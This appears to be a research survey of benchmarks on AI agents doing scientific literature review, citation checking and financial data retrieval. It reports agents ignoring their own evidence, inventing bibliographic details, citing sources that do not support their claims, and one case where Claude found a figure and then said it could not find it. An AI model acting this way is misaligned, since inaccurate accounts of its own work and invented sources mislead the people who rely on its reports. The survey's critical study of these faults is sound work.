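To find the highest score that an agent could realistically reach, the researchers submitted the reviews' own conclusions as if an agent had written them. On 100 reviews, these scored an average F1 of 0.95. Splitting and judging the text therefore loses little when the answer matches the reference. But the test does not measure what a second team of experts would score if they reviewed the same evidence and wrote their own paragraph. They might lose points for stressing other outcomes or including more detail. The study has no independent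 human baseline, so the gap between 0.337 and 0.95 overstates the distance between agents and experts by an unknown amount.

### Newer models

Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard tests the latest models from seven laboratories every month in the clean room, on a fixed set of reviews and on newly published ones. Jung and colleagues report the September 2026 results, which cover 185 reviews published since July 2025. The table shows six of the seven models.

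| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.402 | 0.329 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.295 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.481 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.300 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above the earlier best of 0.337. The other models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead comes entirely from precision, the less reliable of the two measures. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reference facts than any other model but had the lowest precision, and it answered only 180 of the 185 questions. Readers who care most about omissions might prefer it to GPT-6.1 Sol.

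The rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress because the two tests used different sets of reviews. Some of the 2025 reviews may also have been in the newer models' training data, and the clean room cannot stop a model from using what it learned in training. Models released since September may score higher.

### Agents that ignore their own evidence

Some agents in SciConBench overstated a treatment's effect after reading the review that contradicted them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in laboratory and simulation work. The team, led by N. M. Anoop Krishnan (Indian Institute of Technology Delhi) and Kevin Jablonka (Friedrich Schiller University Jena), ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In some tasks the agent followed a known procedure, such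 as running a molecular simulation, and in others it had to form and test ideas, for example to identify the metals in an unknown solution.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer, and link the steps that depended on one another. A result with no link to any later step counted as ignored evidence. In a check on 25 runs, human experts agreed with 95.7% of these labels and links.

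Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and made claims they never tested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list.

The 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. Longer runs give an agent more chances to ignore evidence, which may be why the best-performing model looks worst on this measure.

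| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence at least once (%) | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Made an untested claim (%) | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence (%) | 41 | 21 | 13 |

Ignoring a result did not always lead to a bad answer. Agents ignored results more often on tasks with a known procedure (82%), which they often completed well, than on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), where they did much worse. The paper's figures for individual models are inconsistent. The appendix text gives 4% as the share of runs in which Claude revised its hypothesis, but the table beside it gives 41%. The broad finding that agents seldom revise their hypotheses holds with either figure, but comparisons between the models are less reliable.

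Better instructions or software may not fix the problem. The choice between two kinds of agent software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. The researchers also started agents partway through a task by giving them steps from an earlier successful run. On the tasks that required testing hypotheses, this helped only when the agent received nearly the whole run. When agents were given late steps from a failed run, their success rate on two of these tasks fell to 12% or less, so they rarely recovered from a mistaken line of reasoning.

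The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved searching the open web. But LiveBrowseComp found a similar weakness in web search, where several models rarely used supporting evidence soon after they found it.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) gave agents biological data to analyse, then removed or reversed the evidence behind the right answer. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, so they mostly kept giving an answer that the data no longer supported. The agents had often noticed that the evidence was missing. They often kept their answer even when the evidence was reversed. Chance does not explain these results, because harmless changes, such as shuffling the data and renaming identifiers, left 98% of answers the same.

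## Checking answers against their citations

An agent can attach a working link to a wrong figure or an overconfident conclusion. Before relying on a cited claim, a reader needs to check that the source exists, states the claim, suits that kind of claim, and is current, and that the answer omits nothing that changes the meaning. Checking in this order saves work, because a page's authority is irrelevant if the page does not contain the claim.

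### Whether the source exists

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat assistants could find and read scientific papers. They typed 840 test cases into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash and graded the replies by hand. In one task, the assistant received the exact titles of freely available computer science papers and had to return a bibliographic entry for each. A reply failed if any entry was wrong or missing. The failure rate was 2% to 9% when the query contained three titles and 48% to 98% when it contained ten.

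The greater number of entries explains only part of the rise. Gemini failed on 3% of the three-title queries. If errors were independent, about 1% of its entries would be wrong, and it would have failed on about 10% of the ten-title queries. It actually failed on 48%. GPT-5 often refused or returned too few entries, while Gemini always returned ten and invented details to fill the gaps. In 35% of Gemini's replies to the ten-title queries, at least one identification number led to a different paper.

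Newer models seem to invent fewer sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, checked citations from three Chinese models and found that almost all the cited sources existed. The exception was GLM-5.1, whose invented citations were mostly registration numbers for clinical trials.

Citations can also fail because a real page has gone offline. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 112,000 answers from ten models with web search and found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to dead pages. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, at an address that had gone offline months earlier, so the reader could not check it.

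### Whether the source states the claim

SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the medical references cited in AI answers support those answers. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The rate for whole responses is higher because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported.

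Audits of newer models show a similar gap. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the specific claim ranged across these models from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

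Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make. With a limit of two calls, about 80% of each model's cited claims had support. With 150 calls, the share fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. The scoring rule may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and longer reports may contain more such sentences.

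A model can quote a source accurately and still make a claim that the quotation doesn't fully support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections from four clinical guidelines and asked them to answer 222 questions, backing each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In one answer, Claude recommended aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and not the timing.

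The models had usually read the missing evidence but had not quoted it. When a judge model searched the same sections for further quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the advice came from the guidelines, but a reader would have had to open them to confirm it.

In finance, a number in an agent's answer can appear in the source but mean something different there. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked separately whether each number matched the source and whether it referred to the right entity, measure, period, unit and scope. One question asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group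 held 2,854,645 shares.

A reader who searched the filing for "256" would have found it and might have accepted the answer. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of faulty claims had the right number or arithmetic but the wrong meaning. Some of these errors arose because the agents searched a fixed set of filings and saw only short extracts, so the right evidence never reached the model.

### Whether the source suits the claim

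A page can contain the exact claim it is cited for and still be an unreliable source. In March and April 2026, Seo and colleagues measured this by asking the ten models 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange forums, which cover subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance.

They then scored each cited page using a fixed table that rates, from 1 to 5, how suitable six types of source are for each of ten subjects. The types are official, research, news, wiki or forum, blog or social media, and company. A forum scores 1 for medicine but 5 for computer code, because programmers treat some forums as authoritative. Ten specialists in each subject rated the same combinations, and their ratings closely matched the table.

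Of the 761,495 citations the researchers could evaluate, 27.1% scored 1 or 2. The share was 38.3% for medical, legal and financial pages and 21.1% for other pages. The true shares are probably higher, because websites often blocked the researchers' software from reading forum pages.

Models that chose suitable sources did not necessarily represent them accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% led to a page that did not support the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but pages that did not support the text less often (12.3%).

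Some of the difference in support may come from the method. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers compared the page with the two sentences before each citation, while Anthropic's and Google's systems return the cited passage directly. Those two sentences can include text that the citation does not cover, which would make the first three companies look worse.

An answer often doesn't show how good its sources are. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly did not support the text. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information, found a similar difference between two versions of ChatGPT. Health portals, news sites and blogs made up 54.0% of ChatGPT-5's references, while journal articles made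 up 47.3% of ChatGPT-5 Think's.

Like site ratings, a table of source types cannot distinguish the right filing from one for the wrong year.

### Whether the source is current

In NumTrace, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million as the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026. That number came from the company's first-quarter report, but the year-end figure was $9,227 million. An agent can also make mistakes by reading only the original version of an investment manager's quarterly report of shareholdings, because later amendments may replace the earlier figures or add to them.

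Scientific papers also change between versions. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, reviewers examined an AI-written review of research on training one limb to strengthen the other. Two of its 62 citations were to preprints (drafts posted before formal publication) that differed meaningfully from the published articles. Readers should therefore look for a later version of a paper as well as a retraction notice.

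A check that compares an answer only with the cited page will not detect an outdated source, because the page still supports an old figure that the agent copied accurately.

### What the answer leaves out

An answer can pass every other check and still mislead by omission. On the FinFIRST question about Meta's advertising share, an answer could cite both sources correctly without mentioning that only one of the totals includes Canada. In medicine, an answer misleads in the same way if it gives the average benefit of a treatment but omits a review's warning about weak evidence.

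Omissions are hard to measure because the checker has to know what the answer should have included. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes checking whether an answer preserves the important relationship in its source as well as its wording. The proposal has not yet been tested against human judgments, and the paper does not estimate how common omissions are.

The evidence on one-sided answers is better. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research tools in August 2025, using 303 questions. Of these, 168 covered debated subjects and were worded to favour one side, such as asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Among the deep research tools, 54.7% to 94.8% of answers to these questions did not include points from both sides. A user who asks why a share is undervalued slants the question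 in a similar way, and the reply could be one-sided even if every citation is accurate.

### How automated checking works

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so researchers use language models. DeepTRACE follows these steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the answer into separate statements and marks which ones are relevant to the question.
2. The software records which sources each statement cites.
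3. A web tool fetches the text of every source that the answer lists. It failed on about 15% of addresses, usually because of paywalls or missing pages, and the researchers left those out.
4. A judge model decides whether each source supports each statement, including sources that the statement does not cite.
5. The software compares the citations with the judge's decisions.

The comparison produces several scores, including these:

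- Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations
- Citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all cases in which a listed source supports a statement
- Unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and the judge finds ten cases in which a listed source supports a statement. Citation accuracy is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

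| Tool | Sources listed per answer | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com Deep Research | 57.2 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
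| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

Listing many sources did not guarantee that they supported the answer. You.com listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 Deep Research, yet about three-quarters of You.com's relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

Some of the numbers look unreliable. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text but 50.3% in its table. GPT-5 Deep Research scores exactly 87.5% on three measures, which may be a copying error. Perplexity's scores are also hard to reconcile. More than half of its citations were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had marked as irrelevant.

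### What automated checks miss

A judge model needs the full text of the source, so pasting a link into a chatbot may not be enough. In another PaperAsk task, the assistants received links to three papers and had to say whether each supported a given claim. In 12% to 18% of cases, at least one verdict was wrong or missing. When the researchers supplied the full papers through the developer interface, the failure rate fell to between 1% and 3%.

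Citations to financial tables are hard to check even with the full text, because the same number can appear in several places. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 calculations that GPT-4.1-mini made from company reports. In 27 of them, the result was right but the cited cells did not support it. FinFIRST's unsupported-correct rate measures a similar fault.

The researchers then moved some citations to a cell containing the same number with a different meaning. In one case, a stock index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, and they moved the citation to the wrong year. Jev, a verification model, accepted four of six such errors. It also rejected two of six citations that were still valid after the move. Twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

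Recalculating from structured data avoids some of these mistakes. The *FinVerify* system (2026) checks answers against the labelled values in company filings and redoes the arithmetic. It worked well where a filing contained the required value, but an answer that consistently used the wrong financial item could still pass. When the evidence was insufficient, it often gave no verdict and left the case for a person to decide.

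Studies of how well judge models agree with people give mixed results. In DeepTRACE, two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions about support, and the correlation was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. Seo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.858 between their judge and the majority view of three people on 200 citations. Zhang and colleagues report 0.858 and 0.810 against two people on 70 claims, but both people had co-written the study. Results also depend on which model is the judge. In the OpenBioRQ audit, a GLM model judged that 15.9% of the real citations were to the wrong paper, compared with 10.6% for a Claude Opus model.

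The people who checked DeepTRACE's judge were professional annotators or computer science students, so their agreement with it doesn't show that experts would agree. But the doctors who labelled medical facts for SciConBench also often disagreed with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

Automated checks also pass answers that accurately repeat planted articles.

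### How readers respond to citations

Readers could catch many of these errors by opening the links, but they rarely do, according to research that Seo and colleagues cite. Seo and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues (2025) and Miroyan and colleagues (2026) for the finding that more citations make people trust an answer more, whether or not the citations support it. If so, a tool can gain trust by adding links without becoming more accurate.

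Some tools also list sources that they never cite in the text. In DeepTRACE, this was true of 66.3% of the sources that You.com Deep Research listed. GPT-5 Deep Research cited every source it listed.

Even a citation in the right place is weak evidence that the agent used the page. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved pages and found that its decision to cite a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

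### Twenty figures in one memo

An analyst who uses an agent to write a memo needs every figure in it to be right. Suppose the memo has 20 figures and each has a 90.8% chance of being right, the accuracy that one agent reached in a test with structured financial data. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is:

0.908²⁰ = 14.5%

The 20-figure memo would contain 1.84 wrong figures on average. At 99% accuracy per figure, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so nearly one memo in five would still contain an error. A 95% chance of a memo with no errors requires about 99.7% accuracy per figure.

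Independence means that an error in one figure doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors often come in groups, because an agent that opens the wrong year's filing will probably get every figure from it wrong. If the 20 figures come from five filings, four from each, and the figures from each filing are either all right or all wrong, the chance that the memo has no errors is 0.908⁵, or 62%.

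| How errors occur | All 20 right at 90.8% per figure | All 20 right at 99% per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| In groups of four, one group per filing | 61.7% | 95.1% |
| All 20 together | 90.8% | 99.0% |

The average number of wrong figures is the same in every row, so when errors are grouped, fewer memos are faulty but each faulty memo has more errors. Grouping also makes checking easier. In the example with five filings, checking one figure from each filing would uncover every error.

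Data from Seo and colleagues suggest that citation errors cluster in certain answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 13.1% of them did not support the text. If errors were independent, about 83% of answers would contain at least one such citation, but only 62.9% did. Differences in the number of citations per answer may explain part of the gap.

### Fake references in published research

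Unchecked references have already entered the scientific record. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers, or only about one paper in 900. But the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023, with the sharpest rise beginning in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, but it does not prove that AI wrote any particular reference.

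All of these papers had passed peer review, so readers cannot assume that a journal has checked the reference list. Organisers of major computer science conferences have also reported fabricated references, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026). Several commercial checkers label a reference only as real or fake, without identifying which detail is wrong.

*Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* makes authors responsible for checking references. It advises them to verify by hand every reference a model suggests, using PubMed, journal websites and official documentation, and then to read or inspect the paper to confirm that it supports the specific claim. It also advises them to keep a record of what they checked.

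## What structured financial data changes

Many finance answers are wrong because the agent uses a release for the wrong quarter, relies on a headline with the wrong year, or misreads a table with three similar columns. An agent with access to a financial database can request the value directly instead of finding it on a web page.

### Querying a database instead of finding a page

In the most detailed test of this kind of access, Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, connected agents to a database through MCP. The agents had three tools, which they normally used in this order:

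1. `discover_companies` takes a company's name or stock ticker and returns the database's identifier for it.
2. `discover_company_series` takes that identifier and some keywords and returns the matching measures, which the database calls series.
3. `get_company_fundamentals` takes the company, the series and the period and returns the value.

To find NVIDIA's revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, an agent would look up the company, search its data series for "revenue", choose total revenue rather than one division's revenue, and request the quarter. It would get back a single number in a labelled field. The result would not depend on search rankings, snippets, blocked pages or planted articles.

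An agent that uses a financial database still has to match the figure to the question's entity, period, unit and definition. On the web, it checks these by reading the text around a number. In a database, it makes the same decisions when it picks a series and a period label, and a wrong choice returns a plausible number with no surrounding text that could reveal the error.

MCP standardises how the agent calls the tools but doesn't determine the quality of the data behind them, so the results below measure the effect of the data and the tools built around that data.

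### FinRetrieval

Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, a company that extracts figures from filings, earnings releases and investor presentations for more than 4,000 public companies. They drew 500 values from Daloopa's database, 271 for US companies and 229 for non-US companies. They excluded values that software had tagged without a human check and values that Daloopa had calculated itself, which together make up about 9% of the database.

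GPT-5.1 then wrote a question about each value, using a screenshot of the source document with the right cell highlighted. Every question asks for one number, often an obscure one. One asks for Covestro's inventories of raw materials and supplies at the end of 2020 (€537 million), and another for the number of laser 3D theatre systems that entered IMAX's order backlog in 2018 (ten).

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran in four configurations, using web search with or without the database and with extended reasoning on or off. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran only with the database, bringing the total to 14 configurations. Each agent used its developer's own software and search tool and had two minutes per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

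| Model | Web only | Database | Web only, with reasoning | Database, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0 | 88.0 | 19.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0 | 86.6 | 69.2 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 81.8 | – | 86.0 |

With the database and reasoning, the three larger models scored within 1.6 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error. With web search alone, they were 51 points apart. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most, but it also raised the model's median response time with the database from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds.

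An agent's success depended largely on the second step, finding the right series. Claude Opus's first search returned the right series on 87% of questions, and it answered 92.9% of those questions correctly. When the first search failed, Claude made four to 18 more calls, and its accuracy fell to 76.6%. Standard items such as cash flows were easier to find than operating statistics, which companies name in their own ways.

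GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own. It marked 524 answers from the database configurations as wrong. Kim and Huang checked these by hand and reversed 13 of the decisions. They did not check the answers it marked right, so they don't know how many wrong answers it accepted.

### The 71-point gap

Claude Opus's score rose from 19.8% to 90.8% with structured financial data, but much of that gain had little to do with the quality of the database. The same change raised GPT-5.2's score by 18.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 21.4.

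Claude's search tool returned only snippets, while the OpenAI and Google tools could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files, where companies put most of these figures. Claude also tended to give up, often after finding relevant information. It either kept searching until time ran out or declined to answer. Kim and Huang put its "gave up" rate at 55%, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. Claude averaged 12.3 searches per question and Gemini 4.1.

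Daloopa describes one such case in its own account of the study. Claude was looking for the aluminium company Alcoa's maintenance cost forecast and found the right figure, $10 million, in a search result. It ran five more searches to confirm it, then reported that it could not find the amount.

Kim and Huang attribute about 35 of the 71 points to giving up and 36 to the search tool. This split is rough, because they did not test Claude with a tool that opens pages or with an instruction to commit to an answer. They write in the main text that only Claude's search tool was limited to snippets, but in an appendix that the limit affected all the models. The two causes are also hard to separate, because an agent that cannot open the source has good reason to doubt a snippet and may give up as a result.

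The scoring also treats a refusal like a wrong number, though an analyst would much rather have the refusal. The paper implies that Claude, which had the worst score in the study, gave up on 55% of all questions. If so, it gave wrong figures on at most 25% of questions, compared with about 30% for Gemini, which scored 69.2%. Daloopa instead says that 55% of Claude's failures were cases of giving up, which would mean it gave wrong figures on up to 36% of questions.

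For an agent that can open pages, then, the database added about 20 points. That figure probably flatters the database too, because every question came from it and so every answer was in it. An analyst will sometimes need a figure that the database lacks, and the agent must then return to the web. Suppose the database held 80% of the figures an analyst asked for, and Gemini matched its web-only accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be:

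0.8 × 90.6% + 0.2 × 69.2% = 86.3%

The gain over web search alone would shrink from 21 points to 17. The models also date from 2025, and web search has improved since, which may have narrowed the gap further. Daloopa chose the questions itself, so the size of the gain on an analyst's ordinary work is unknown. Some gain is very likely, because all three agents improved by far more than the margin of error.

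### Fiscal periods and the other remaining errors

Kim and Huang traced each of the 46 questions that Claude Opus got wrong with the database and reasoning.

| Cause | Errors | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | 29 | 63.0 | Requests the year after the right one |
| Wrong series | 9 | 19.6 | Gives gross production instead of net |
| Other | 7 | 15.2 | Gives the year-to-date total instead of the quarter's |
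| Wrong sign | 1 | 2.2 | Misreads a negative value |

Most of the period errors come from how periods are labeled. Many Japanese companies have a financial year that runs from April to March, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 can reasonably be called either 2022 or 2023. Daloopa's database uses the starting year.

| Months covered | Name by ending year | Label in the database |
|---|---|---|
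| April 2021 to March 2022 | 2022 | 2021FY |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 2023 | 2022FY |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 2024 | 2023FY |

An agent was asked for a company's revenue in the fiscal year ended March 2023 and requested 2023FY from a database. The database returned the figure for April 2023 to March 2024, one year too late. The agent had interpreted the question correctly and chosen the right company and series, and the number was accurate for the period it covered. If the company's revenue was growing by 5% a year, the answer would be about 5% too high, and a reader would have little reason to suspect an error.

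The same rule could reproduce the error in the NVIDIA headline. NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 began in January 2025, so a database that labels fiscal years by the calendar year in which they start would list it as 2025. An agent that requested the third quarter of 2026 would then get $115.8 billion instead of $57.0 billion, even though the database contains official figures.

Period labels cause other problems. In March 2021 the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. The database stores forecasts under the period in which the company announced them, so this one is under 2020FY. Agents that requested the first quarter of 2022 got $60 million, from a later forecast. The database stores Marriott Vacations' contract sales for all of 2020 ($656 million) under the fourth quarter, so a request for the full year misses them.

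These conventions explain why agents did worse on companies outside the United States. Claude Opus answered 93.4% of the questions about US companies correctly and 87.8% of the others. For companies whose financial year ended in December, accuracy was almost the same in both groups (95.6% and 95.8%). Accuracy was 78.6% for companies with a September year-end and 64.7% for those with a March year-end, though these figures are based on only 42 and 17 questions.

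Daloopa argues that better documentation of its labels could address most of the errors, but it has not published a test of this. Claude got 454 of the 500 questions right. Correcting all 29 period errors would bring the total to 483, or 96.6%, and raise the chance that a 20-figure memo has no errors from about 15% to about 50%. Correcting the nine wrong-series errors as well would bring accuracy to 98.4%, below the 99% that Daloopa describes as within sight.

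Fixing the documentation would help only with this database. Another provider may name years by when they end, and an agent that has learned Daloopa's rule would then be wrong in the opposite direction. A safer design would return the first and last dates of the period with every value, so that the agent could check them against the question.

### Questions that a table cannot answer

FinRetrieval tests only the retrieval of single values. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of questions with a different data provider. They built their own MCP server for data from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, with tools that return items such as income statements, revenue by region and earnings call transcripts. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, used these tools to answer 5,703 questions from FinDER, another group's benchmark on company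 filings.

The model correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions about financial statements and 50% of the other 4,713, which covered subjects such as accounting policies and risks. The tools returned clearly relevant data for 668 of the financial statement questions but only 636 of the others. Where the data was relevant, the model answered 80.4% of the multi-step calculations correctly.

The study had no web-only condition, so it does not show how much the database helped. It does show the limit of that help, because financial databases have no fields for most of what a filing says about risks, strategy or legal disputes. Some of the errors also came from FinDER's questions, which were written for readers with one filing in front of them. A question could therefore omit the year, and a database query without a year has no single answer.

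Agents still struggle with multi-step work even when they have access to the right documents. They scored modestly on Finance Agent v2 although they could search US filings directly, and a financial plugin did not improve results on FinSearchComp's complex investigations.

### Agents that had the right tool and searched the web

An agent with a database also has to choose to use it. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice with CAIA, a benchmark on cryptocurrency markets from the company Surf AI and Princeton University. Crypto suits the question because blockchains, the public ledgers that record every transaction, give a definite answer to many questions, while the web is full of paid promotion and scams.

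The researchers began with more than 10,000 questions from over 3,000 users and reduced them to 178 tasks, each tied to a date or a point in a blockchain's history. Language models filtered the questions first, and 92 specialists reviewed what was left. For each task, the researchers confirmed that some sequence of tool calls led to the right answer. Seventeen models then tried every task five times without tools and five times with 23 tools, including web search, market data and blockchain databases. A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which its majority answer was right.

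Without tools, the models scored between 12% and 28%. With tools, GPT-5 scored highest at 67.4%, followed by the open model GPT-OSS 120B at 62.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly lower with tools (17.4%) than without (20.8%). Sixteen people from university blockchain clubs and young crypto companies averaged 80% with the same tools, but were tested on only about 18 tasks, a tenth of the total.

| Tool | Calls | Share of calls (%) |
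|---|---|---|
| Google search | 11,626 | 49.6 |
| Specialised blockchain tools | 8,351 | 35.6 |
| Opening web pages | 1,743 | 7.4 |
| Twitter search | 1,388 | 5.9 |
| Running code | 355 | 1.5 |

Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of the calls, which Dai and colleagues call a "tool selection catastrophe". For example, one task was to find how many new tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a site for creating cryptocurrencies. A single call to the data service DefiLlama returns the number, but no model solved the task. The models searched the web, found outdated blog posts, refined their searches, turned to Twitter and assembled an answer from speculation, without calling any of the blockchain tools.

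The overall share is weaker evidence than this case because it counts calls rather than answers, and agents tend to run several web searches in a row, while one database call may be enough. Only 77 of the 178 tasks concern activity recorded on a blockchain. Many of the others ask about a project's design or security, for which the project's own website may be the right source. The researchers also did not count how many wrong answers came from misinformation. They had no web-only condition, so GPT-5's rise from 27.5% to 67.4% combines the effects of web search and the specialised data. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) adds that CAIA tests whether agents can gather historical data but does not assess the quality of longer analyses.

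FinRetrieval's agents used their database readily, perhaps because they had three plainly named tools and every question was about a company figure. CAIA's agents had 23 tools and more varied questions. A developer can respond by offering fewer tools or telling the agent which source to try first for each kind of figure, but neither study tested such instructions.

### FORCE-Bench

In *FinRetrieval*, agents with the same database reached nearly the same accuracy. They did not in Pauli, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE-Bench*, a test from Microsoft in which Microsoft's own Finance Agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot came first. The benchmark has 251 questions of three types:

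- 100 questions about a company's internal accounts, such as how much a customer owes on a given date. The accounts are invented and sit in Microsoft's business software, Dynamics 365, which every agent could query through MCP.
- 126 questions about the performance of public companies, such as Caterpillar's average ratio of long-term debt to equity over three years.
- 25 requests for a structured report on a company.

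GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 0 to 1 on up to eight qualities. The table gives the overall score and three of the eight.

| Quality | Microsoft Finance Agent | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy (internal accounts only) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Citations | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Depth | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

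The test conditions favoured Microsoft's agent. All four systems had 60 seconds for each question of the first two types and 300 seconds for a report. GPT-5.5 ran at its lowest reasoning effort, and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. Pauli and colleagues chose these settings to imitate a chat, where users expect a quick reply, but the rival agents often needed many calls, with Claude Haiku making a median of 12 calls on the public-company questions.

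When the researchers raised the limit to 300 seconds for every question and restored the default reasoning effort, the gap narrowed on most qualities. By their account, the 60-second limit had lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.26 points, more than the Finance Agent's 0.10-point lead over it. The exact effect is unclear because the paper gives two figures for Claude Opus's accuracy under the time limit, 0.56 and 0.27, and describes the reasoning settings in two ways.

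Microsoft also developed the agent and the benchmark together. Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's lead comes partly from signals that its rivals never received. The benchmark measures accuracy only on the invented internal accounts. For public companies, it scores qualities such as structure, citations and dates, so an answer with the wrong ratio could still score well if it was clearly laid out and named a source.

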